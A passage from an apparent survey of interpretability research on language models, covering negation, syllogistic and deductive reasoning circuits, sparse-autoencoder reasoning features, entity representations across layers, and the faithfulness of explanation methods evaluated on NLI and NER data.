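In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that had correctly answered the original question often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

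In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifts the vector at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Yoon and colleagues then identified components that respond to the shift:

- Some attention heads retrieve the original answer, such as Madrid, and do so less under negation.
- Other heads promote the right category of answer, such as cities.
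- Certain neurons promote a favoured member of the category, such as Paris, largely regardless of which answer the question excludes.

Resetting the selected heads or neurons to the states they had without negation changed the model's preferences more than resetting randomly chosen ones. The same components were still active, but less so, when the model wrongly repeated its answer. Removing the selected heads' contribution to the original answer corrected only about 5% of these errors, while doubling the neurons' response to negation changed the answer in about 41%.

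Both accounts may be right, each for its own task. "Not gas" requires an answer that depends on the excluded term, whereas any city other than Madrid answers the question about Spain. A model can usually succeed on the second task by weakening "Madrid" and defaulting to a city it tends to produce, without inferring what the negation excludes.

The two studies show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has failed to register a negation, but neither shows how a model gets from "not" to the label "contradiction".

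### When logic and knowledge conflict

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and its validity depends only on its form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C and B. By swapping activations between runs, they found a circuit, a small set of connected components, that works roughly as follows:

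1. Early heads favour B by repeating the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice.
3. One head in particular suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

Disabling the circuit lowered performance, while keeping only the circuit's heads restored it fully. But suppressing a repeated term is not the same as applying a rule of logic. In "All A are B. All C are B", B is also repeated, and suppressing it could lead to "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results cannot rule out this error.

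How well the circuit works also depends on what the sentences are about. Keeping only the circuit still restored much of the performance when the premises were true, such as "All men are humans", but not when they were false, such as "All people are blond". Disabling the circuit still lowered performance with false premises. Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads contribute world knowledge. Replacing the subject of the syllogism should make no difference, but it lowered the average preference for the correct answer when the syllogisms used real words, though not when they used letters. The effect varied greatly between examples.

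Much larger models have similar trouble. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether syllogisms were valid. One example argues from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" that some dogs are cats, which is valid but false. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step:

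| Syllogism | Conclusion | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100% | 98.7% |
| valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| invalid | false | 98.0% | 100% |

To see how a model represents validity and truth, the researchers took its average activation when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". They computed a truth direction in the same way, using judgements of whether a statement is true. In two models, the validity and truth directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the truth direction in some late layers changed judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed judgements of truth.

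The directions for two other yes/no tasks had similarities of between −0.17 and 0.13 to the validity direction. One of these tasks used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors but did not reliably make the two directions less similar. It may help less with other models or prompts. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often justified the same belief-driven answer. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers of a 2026 competition on the problem balanced its 960 syllogisms by validity and believability, and penalised systems whose accuracy depended on content.

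Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer chains of deduction in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They gave models facts and rules made of letters, with worked examples to imitate. At each step, the model had to choose a known fact, decide whether it needed another one, and choose a rule.

For each of these decisions, the researchers changed one relevant fact or rule in the prompt and then restored some heads to their states from the original run. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring 30 of the 1,024 heads recovered almost all of the original preference between two facts or two rules. For the decision about whether to stop, restoring a similar share of heads recovered roughly 60% to 85% of the original preference across the models.

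Disabling the main heads for all three decisions reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it much less. The models could still write in the format of a deduction, but the steps no longer made sense.

These heads may do more than deduction. Disabling them also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and in one example the model could no longer read the information in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues note that setting the heads' outputs to zero may itself have caused part of the damage.

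Their circuit covers several steps and choices between rules, which the syllogism circuit does not. However, they searched for it using letters, where prior beliefs can hardly interfere. Kim and colleagues' letter-based circuit failed on false premises, which is a reason to repeat the search with rules such as "If something is a dog, it is a cat".

### Reasoning, or words that go with it

A component can seem to represent reasoning because it responds to phrases that people use when they reason. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with sparse autoencoder features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Researchers often look for reasoning features by choosing those that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text, but worked solutions also contain more phrases like "Let's break down".

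Sparse autoencoders may favour such phrases because their training penalises the total size of the features they use. In a simplified case where the features are at right angles, the penalty might reduce each feature by 0.15 and set any smaller ones to zero. A cue word with a single feature of size 1 would keep 0.85. Reasoning spread over 100 features of size 0.1 would have the same overall strength but would disappear entirely.

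Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words most associated with it into ordinary text. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

Gemini 3 Pro helped examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should still activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

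This test is strict, since a few well-chosen counterexamples can make a useful but imperfect detector fail. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models represent reasoning across many features at once. Their results undermine using a contrast to infer what a single feature means, and finding most of the directions and subspaces above also started with a contrast.

| Study | Control for wording | What remains untested |
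|---|---|---|
| Aljaafari and colleagues | The two hypotheses share most of their words. | whether the subspaces respond to the operation or to words such as "not" |
| Zhou and colleagues | The prompts in a pair differ only in the negation, and each question appears in four templates. | negation without an explicit marker, as in "unhappy" |
| Yoon and colleagues | Each question has four versions, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". | negation words that leave the answer unchanged |
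| Kim and colleagues | Numbers replace letters, and "Each … is" replaces "All … are". | invalid syllogisms |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | A comparison task uses the same nouns. | how the model works out validity |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The heads have similar effects in three prompt formats. | rules that conflict with world knowledge |

The gap matters most for Aljaafari and colleagues, whose study is the only one of the six about NLI labels. They say that combining every operation with every label remains to be done. Negation would be an easy place to start. "The engineer did not complete the project" contradicts "The engineer completed the project" but follows from "The engineer abandoned the project". A direction that responds equally in both cases probably tracks the word "not". If it responds only to the contradiction, and still does when "failed to complete" replaces "did not complete",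 the wording is a much less likely explanation. A direction that represents negation, rather than contradiction in general, should also respond less to contradictions that come from antonyms.

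## Where in a language model is it recorded that words name an entity?

Names raise a similar difficulty, because three separate facts about a name usually occur together. Take the sentence "The University of Georgia opened a library in Athens".

| Question | Answer for "Athens" | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Do these words form a mention? | Yes, a mention of one word. | marking "library in Athens" as the name |
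| What type of thing does it name? | a location | an organisation |
| Which particular entity is it? | the city in the US state of Georgia | the capital of Greece |

An entity tagger answers only the first two questions, so its tag would still be correct if it confused the two cities. To continue the text, a language model also needs the third answer, and it may store the three in different places.

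### Edge probing and amnesic probing in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the layers at which BERT's vectors contain different kinds of linguistic information, including OntoNotes entity types. Their method, edge probing, gives a probe only the vectors inside a marked span of words, so the entity probe had to classify mentions but not find them.

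They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before, and calculated

expected layer = Σ ℓ × gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ),

where gain(ℓ) is the improvement in F1 from adding layer ℓ. If layer 1 adds six points, layer 2 adds one and layer 10 adds one, the expected layer is (6 + 2 + 10) / 8 = 2.25, although some mentions need layer 10. In a second measure, the probe learned how much weight to give each layer.

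The study placed entity labelling after part-of-speech tagging and parsing, and before semantic roles (who did what to whom), but entities fit this order only loosely. The probe could label many mentions from layer 1, but others needed much higher layers, and the learned layer weights were only weakly concentrated near the top. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers favoured the city, then switched to the sports team after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one getting "smoked".

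To test whether BERT uses entity information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and measured the damage:

1. Train a linear probe to predict each word's entity label.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always answering "not a name".
4. Check how well BERT still predicts words.

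Removing a direction w of length 1 from a vector h gives h − (h·w)w. For h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h·w is 3, and the result is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along w.

The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, at predicting a word when it is visible in the input and when it is hidden.

| | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BERT unchanged | 94.0 | 57.7 |
| Random directions removed | 92.6 | 56.9 |
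| Entity directions removed | 83.1 | 48.4 |

Removing the entity directions did much more harm than removing the same number of random directions. By contrast, removing information about where phrases start did not lower BERT's accuracy on visible words, even though a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not indicate how much BERT's predictions depended on a property.

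The labels covered every word, including the 86% that are not part of a name, so the experiment removed information about whether a word is part of a name together with information about what type of entity it names. The experiment therefore cannot show whether BERT needed the information that "Athens" is a name or the information that it is a place.

Elazar and colleagues also removed the entity directions from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. With the word hidden, accuracy fell most when they removed the directions from layer 4 of 12. With the word visible, it fell most at layer 11, by 31 points. The visible-word result roughly agrees with edge probing, which also used visible words and found entity information towards the top. For parts of speech, edge probing found the information in early layers, but removing it did the most damage in layer 11.

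There are several reasons why the methods can disagree:

- A layer may contain information that only later layers use, or that no layer uses.
- Later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed, so that removing it does little harm even where BERT normally relies on it.
- The removed directions may also carry related information, and a linear probe can't detect what BERT stores non-linearly.
- The measured task differs. Edge probing scores entity labels, whereas amnesic probing scores word prediction, which for a visible word mostly means reproducing it.

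The original removal method also does more damage than necessary. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. When coarse part-of-speech information was removed, accuracy on visible words fell from 94.1% to 73.0% with the original method, 86.9% with mean projection and 90.2% with LEACE.

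Dobrzeniecka and colleagues left out entity labels because they did not have the data and expected to learn little from it. The 11-point drop for entities is therefore probably an overestimate. Some effect is likely to remain, since removing random directions caused a drop of only 1.4 points.

### Finding mentions from the first layers

Newer work mostly studies models that process text from left to right. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's vector can reflect only the text up to that point. Researchers therefore usually examine the vector at a name's last token.

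Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, took up the first question on its own. ToMMeR is a detector with 274,000 parameters that reads the vectors of a frozen language model, in the main experiment those of layer 6 in Llama 3.2 1B. It considers every stretch of up to 25 tokens and calculates how well pairs of tokens match:

m(i, j) = cos(Q zᵢ, K zⱼ),

where z is a token's vector, Q and K are learned linear maps, and cos is the cosine similarity. For "University of Georgia", the detector combines five numbers into a probability: the match between "University" and "Georgia", the highest and lowest match between "Georgia" and the tokens after "University", and separate scores for "Georgia" and the next token, "opened". The next token helps because the vector at "Georgia" cannot reflect whether "Press" follows.

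The detector learned from about 46,000 text samples in which GPT-3.5 had marked entities, using only the entities' boundaries. A second round of training added mentions that the detector had predicted and GPT-3.5 had missed. The researchers then tested it on 13 English NER datasets without training it on any of them.

| Test data | Recall |
|---|---|
| MultiNERD | 98.6% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 94.8% |
| OntoNotes | 73.0% |
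| ACE 2005 | 42.0% |
| All 13 datasets pooled | 92.6% |
| Chinese Wikipedia text | 40.7% |

Unlike the training data, ACE 2005 counts pronouns as mentions and includes the article in mentions such as "the president". Recall was between 85% and 91% on French, Spanish and German.

Pooled precision was only 23% against the datasets' own labels. Many of the extra mentions are ones the annotators were never asked to mark. To estimate how many were real, Morand and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge 10,000 of the detector's predictions by Wikipedia's definition of an entity, and people checked 1,800 of them. After correcting for GPT-4.1 mini's tendency to accept too many predictions, the researchers estimated precision at about 89%.

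This figure comes from a different test than the 93% recall. Recall was 71% and 68% on the two datasets that the judge relabelled, which contain many more mentions. The researchers also define mentions broadly, counting concepts such as "philosopher" and "oxidation process", so the detector may be responding largely to noun phrases, of which names are one kind.

The detector performed almost at its best after the first of the model's 16 layers, and its performance fell noticeably only at the last. Information about entity mentions is therefore available very early, but some of it may come from the tokens themselves, for example from capital letters or familiar surnames. Training the same detector on a network with random weights would show how much comes from the tokens.

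Detectors for different left-to-right models mostly marked the same stretches of text. Except for the smallest models, their overlap was above 75%, measured as twice the number of shared mentions divided by the total number in both sets. The researchers conclude that mention detection emerges from language modelling, but all the detectors learned from the same annotated text, which would also make them agree.

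*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism by which early layers join word pieces. Attention brings in a signal from the preceding pieces, and the next part of the layer combines that signal with the current piece. But the experiments used only words that also exist as a single token, so it is unclear whether rare names work the same way.

### Types in the middle layers

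Answering the second question seems to take more layers. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) took 20 sentences for each of 20 narrow types, such as "politician" or "mountain", and compared the vectors of pairs of mentions. Their measure is, in effect, the chance that two mentions of the same type have more similar vectors than two mentions of different types, so 0.5 means that similarity gives no information about type.

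The experiment covered 416 places in Llama 3.1 8B. The highest score, 0.78, came from the value vectors in block 17 of 32, and the last layers scored much lower. Value vectors hold what an attention layer can pass on to other positions, so they would be a sensible place for type information that later words need. However, the experiment measured only similarity and did not test whether anything is passed on. The best scores for other models ranged from 0.56 for a Gemma model to 0.74 for T5.

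The vectors may still contain type information when the score here is low. The comparison gives every direction in the vector its natural weight, whereas a trained probe can give little or no weight to directions unrelated to type. Shachar and colleagues trained a small network on top of these vectors to bring mentions of the same type together.

### Telling one entity from another

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied the third question in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), using about 165,000 sentences that mention 7,877 known entities. They gave each sentence twice in a row to GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B, and took the vector at the second occurrence of the name, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence.

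They then calculated each entity's average vector, or centre, and assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Two measures describe the resulting clusters:

- Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity.
- Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that fall in its own cluster.

Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Georgia the state. Eight are nearest to the centre of the state's cluster, and so are four mentions of Georgia the country. The cluster has a purity of 8/12, or 0.67, and an inverse purity of 8/10, or 0.8. Their harmonic mean, the F1, is 0.73.

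Names make this hard in two ways. First, a name can refer to several entities. The researchers measured this ambiguity by the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to each entity. "Oxford" referred to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each, which gives an entropy of 1.20 with natural logarithms. "Ohio" referred to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives 0.22. Second, an entity can have several names. The basketball team Saski Baskonia also appears as "Taugrés".

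Averaged across difficulty levels, the scores of the models' best layers were between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 for variable ones. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. The two Georgias were mixed together at the start and clearly separate by layer 8. Entities with very different names remained difficult, such as Saski Baskonia, which scored only 0.5.

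With each vector reduced from 4,096 numbers to 20, Llama 2 7B still reached an F1 of 0.90, about 3% below its score with the full vectors. Across the models, separation was best about a fifth of the way through the layers, and a linear probe on the 20 numbers also scored around 0.9.

The reduction method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The result therefore shows that these entities can be separated in a small linear subspace, but not that the model itself groups them there. The random vectors are a weak baseline because they did not go through this step. Static word vectors went through it and scored much lower, but they are identical for every occurrence of "Georgia", so they could never separate the two entities with that name.

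Two further tests concern what the model does with the information. In one, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[name] was founded in". On average, 71% of the completions matched the most common completion for that organisation when its names were similar, but only 39% did when they were very different. This fits the idea that poorly separated entities lead to inconsistent answers, but unusual alternative names are probably also rarer in the training data, which could also explain the difference.

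In the other test, Sakata and colleagues replaced X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" with a mention's vector. With vectors from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the model can use the vector. But in the example they give, the options are San Diego and San Francisco, and a vector that held only the word "Diego" would be enough to choose correctly. Accuracy was also only weakly related to how well an entity's vectors were separated (r = 0.18).

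### Recovering the name itself

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether the vector at a name's last token contains the whole name. They inserted that vector into a model along with a prompt trained to make the model write out the name. One of their models splits 87% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test data into several tokens, so a model may have to produce all of "Mand-el-bro-t" from the vector at "t".

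| What Phi-2 had to write out | From the vector alone | With the original text as well |
|---|---|---|
| Names | about 65% | 93% |
| Random sequences of three tokens | 9% | 19% |

Without the text, the comparison unfairly favors names, because a model that knows a name can guess its beginning from its end. Frequent names were easier, and frequency mattered more than length. The second column is better evidence, because there the model could copy both names and random sequences from the text. The random sequences always had the same length, yet the model did far better with names, so it must have some way of finding where a name starts.

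The experiment also shows that the last token often does not hold the complete name. When the name is still in the text, the model can look it up.

### Attention directions and entity copying

Attention heads look up information. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined a head in GPT-2 Small that helps complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". Earlier work had described it as a "name mover", a head that copies a name to the end of the prompt.

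The score that determines how strongly position i attends to position j depends on a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits this score into a sum of separate terms:

score(i, j) = Σ σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ),

where x is a position's vector and each k is one direction of the head. The seventh direction gave "Jerry" 2.87 and "Mary" 2.78, but "went" −4.33 and "gave" −4.17. The 28th was high for names and low for words such as "the" and "of", and it was higher for the first "Kevin" in a sentence (5.22) than for the second (2.07).

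These numbers describe what the directions respond to. The seventh direction also favours objects over actions, so it may separate nouns from verbs more than it identifies names. Ahmad and colleagues intervened on the whole model by learning which directions they could switch off. With about 9% left, GPT-2 still made the same prediction in 77% of cases. This is evidence that the remaining directions matter together, but not that either direction matters on its own. They altered individual directions only for pronouns, which turned "he" into "she" and vice versa. They describe the causal role of each direction as an open question.

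He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, made more direct interventions in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They used prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name, with 100 famous people. To find out which layers can fetch the name, they allowed only a window of 8 to 12 layers to have access to it:

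1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the vector at "Einstein".
2. Insert it into a prompt with an unrelated word in that place, run the window, and save the vector at the end of the prompt.
3. Insert this second vector into a fresh run of the unrelated prompt at the end of the window, and let the model answer.

No window of layers in the first half of the network produced the name. Success peaked around layer 20, fell around layer 24 and rose again near the end. Blocking attention to the name did the most harm around layer 20 and near the end. The late layers can therefore fetch the name and are usually necessary for doing so.

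This is consistent with the finding that early layers separate entities best. In step 1, the early layers process the name before the window begins. They probably build the information at the name's position, and later layers carry it to the answer.

The other words in the prompt matter too. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name, but let the end of the prompt attend to it, almost half of the answers referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". The model had evidently identified the person but not the exact name, so the third question has two parts that a model can get right separately. In two of the five prompt types, many answers were wrong, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". Restoring the final position's attention to the name corrected nearly all of these, though not always to the exact wording.

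These other words mostly do not store the name. When only these words could attend to the name, and the end of the prompt could not, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a true description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" corrected some answers, but a false description or "a human" hardly helped. The evidence comes from a single model. All the names also belong to famous people, and recognizing a rare surname might depend more on the surrounding words.

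### What can be read and what is used

The studies differ most in what the researchers changed inside the model.

| Study | Question | Best place found | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | type | layer 1 for many mentions, much higher for others | none |
| Elazar and colleagues | mention and type together | layer 4 or 11 of 12 | removed entity directions |
| Morand and colleagues (ToMMeR) | mention | nearly all layers | none |
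| Shachar and colleagues | type | block 17 of 32 | none |
| Sakata and colleagues | which entity | a fifth of the way up | inserted a mention's vector into a question |
| Morand and colleagues (writing out names) | exact name | middle layers | inserted a mention's vector after a learned prompt |
| Ahmad and colleagues | mention, possibly | one head in GPT-2 | switched off many directions together |
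| He and colleagues | which entity and exact name | two groups of late layers | moved vectors and blocked attention |

Where the last column has "none", the result shows only that someone can read the information from the model. Inserting a vector shows that the model can use it in a new setting, but the model may not normally work that way. The copying study gives the best evidence of normal use, because blocking attention to the name in an ordinary prompt stops the model from answering. For types, the only evidence of use in the table comes from BERT, and it doesn't separate type from mention.

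Finding where a probe works best is not enough to fill that gap, because another place may be better for changing the model's output. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports on a task in which objects move in and out of boxes. A probe could tell from the vector at a box's label that something had been removed, but changing this information there did not change the answer. In Llama 70B, the answer depended on information at the objects' own tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), shifting a name's vector along a direction for competence changed the choices of three models. The mismatch was small in one of them, Ministral, where layer 10 was best for reading this direction and layer 8 for changing it. An experiment on entity types in Llama would therefore have to try other layers and positions besides block 17 and the last token of the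 name.

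## Can these tasks tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one?

Explanation methods give a reason for a single prediction, such as why a model labelled a pair of sentences "contradiction", either by marking the words that mattered or by producing a written sentence. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it describes what the model actually used. NLI and NER are often used to evaluate these methods because people have marked the words that support thousands of labels, and researchers can compare a method's choices with theirs. A close match shows that an explanation is plausible, but faithfulness has to be tested in a different way.

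### Reasons that people gave

For e-SNLI, an extension of SNLI, 6,325 crowdworkers explained labels that other people had already chosen (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Each worker saw a sentence pair with its label, highlighted the essential words, and then wrote a reason that used at least half of them.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. | A man is touching a truck. | entailment | Leaning over the truck implies touching it. |
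| A child laughs in a swing, and a woman stands behind her (shortened). | A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing. | neutral | The two may not be mother and daughter. |
| An adult dressed in black holds a stick. | An adult is walking away, empty-handed. | contradiction | Holding a stick takes a hand. |

For entailment pairs, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction pairs, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. In a sample of 1,000 reasons, Camburu and colleagues judged about 10% wrong or incomplete overall, but nearly 20% for entailment pairs.

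Annotation artifacts help a network much less with writing a correct reason than with choosing a label. A network that received only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right but about 7 of the reasons. Even a network that received both sentences, chose a label and then wrote a reason gave a correct reason for only 35% of its correct labels.

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, so that one network wrote a reason and a second chose the label from that reason alone. About 64% of the reasons were then correct, and label accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. In this setup the written reason does determine the label. But the second network recovered the label from human reasons 96.8% of the time, so phrases like "does not imply" may signal the label whatever the rest of the sentence says.

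In *TriggerNER*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected something similar for names. An entity trigger is a group of words that helps explain why a person would recognise a name. In a sentence about the restaurant Rumble Fish, "had ... lunch at" is one trigger and "where the food" is another. Annotators marked 14,708 triggers in a fifth of the training sentences of CoNLL-2003 and of a biomedical dataset. The researchers replaced each name with its type so that the annotators would focus on the context.

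A tagger trained on 20% of the CoNLL-2003 sentences, with triggers marked, did about as well as an ordinary tagger trained on 70%. Triggers therefore help train a tagger, but the result doesn't show that ordinary taggers rely on them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined e-SNLI with six other datasets in a benchmark for explanations that consist of marked words. None of the seven is an NER dataset. ERASER measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness, for which it has two scores:

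comprehensiveness = p(all words) − p(without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(all words) − p(only the marked words)

Here p is the model's probability for the label it originally chose. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90 in the example of the man and the truck, and an explanation method marks "leans over" and "touching".

- Without these words, the hypothesis becomes "A man is a truck". If the probability falls to 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.
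- With only these words, the input is "leans over" and "touching". If the probability is 0.80, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency, because the marked words alone should be nearly enough to produce the prediction.

Many methods score every word instead of marking some of them. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows the methods' e-SNLI scores for a BERT-based model. One of the methods, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs.

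| Method | Agreement with people (1 is perfect) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention weights do only slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. LIME scores best in every column, so on this dataset the most faithful method by these measures is also the most plausible. LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness scores partly because it learns from altered inputs and the scores are also computed from altered inputs.

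### When the right explanation looks wrong

People mark the words that would lead a person to the label. If a model reaches the same label by a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to mark words that people would leave out. For example, a second model might also give "entailment" 0.90 for the man and the truck, but only because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise.

| Marked words | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
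|---|---|---|---|
| "leans over", "touching" | full | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| "man", "truck" in both sentences | none | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

The first explanation would reassure a user, and it is wrong about this model. The second looks useless but reveals the shortcut.

The annotation rules make this worse. Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to ignore the parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats, which are the words the overlap shortcut relies on. For neutral pairs, workers could not highlight the premise. On these pairs, a model that ignored the premise could therefore match the human highlights perfectly. A faithful explanation of a model that compared the two sentences would score lower because it highlighted premise words.

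Triggers have the same problem. The annotators never saw the names, so triggers contain only words from the context. Agarwal and colleagues found that taggers do better with the name alone than with the context alone. If a tagger labels "Germany" a location because it has learned the word, the faithful explanation is "Germany", which can never match a trigger.

One of the ERASER baselines can predict labels accurately even when the words it selects don't closely match human marks. One part of the model selects words, and another chooses the label from those words alone. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the first part on human marks, the model's label F1 on e-SNLI was 0.917, and its selected words matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.692. Without that training, the match dropped to 0.379, but the label F1 was still 0.903.

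DeYoung and colleagues consider such models faithful by construction. That description fits the second part, which receives only the words the first part selects. But the first part processes the whole pair, so it could determine the label itself and encode it in an arbitrary choice of words.

People who agree on a label can also differ in their reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written reasons into eight kinds. Six are based on the text, such as word meaning or missing information, and two are based on knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with at least three reasons each, 61.2% had reasons of more than one kind. The share was 78% for entailment pairs.

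People can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example, two people marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One argued that nobody wears the two together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. An explanation method that marked the same words would match both people without showing which reason, if either, resembled the model's. People can also highlight different words for essentially the same reason.

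### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights once seemed a ready-made explanation, because they sum to one and show how much each position contributes to the next step. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea on recurrent networks for several tasks. In their SNLI model, the weights covered the premise words and depended on the hypothesis.

Jain and Wallace first compared how attention ranked the words with rankings from gradients and from deleting one word at a time. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. On SNLI, attention had an average τ of 0.36 to 0.42 with gradients, depending on the label, and about 0.44 with deletion. In a simpler model without recurrence, the agreement with gradients was higher, at 0.53 to 0.59. They suspect that recurrence lowers the agreement because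 it mixes information from other words into each position's vector, so a high weight at "stick" need not mean that the word "stick" mattered.

Deletion agreed much better with gradients than with attention on every dataset except SNLI, so this evidence against attention is weaker for NLI than for the other tasks.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can show which word was responsible.

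Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each example, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This worked, but the weights differed less from the original's than in the earlier experiment.

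They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore carry information about which words are useful. On one of the four datasets, which concerns types of anaemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones.

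Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a prediction can have several explanations, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first meaningless. They also warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, so the two papers give fairly similar practical advice.

The dispute remains open for NLI. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks with two labels and left NLI to later work. Jain and Wallace left out models that attend in both directions between the sentences, such as the decomposable attention model, where attention is most directly tied to single words.

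### Deleting words or replacing them

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same weakness as other deletion methods. When deletion leaves an input like "A man is a truck", the probability may fall because an important word is gone or because the sentence no longer makes sense.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples, excluding words that indicate a label. They did the same with 50 random sets of words of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved the prediction less well than the explanation did, so 50% is no better than chance.

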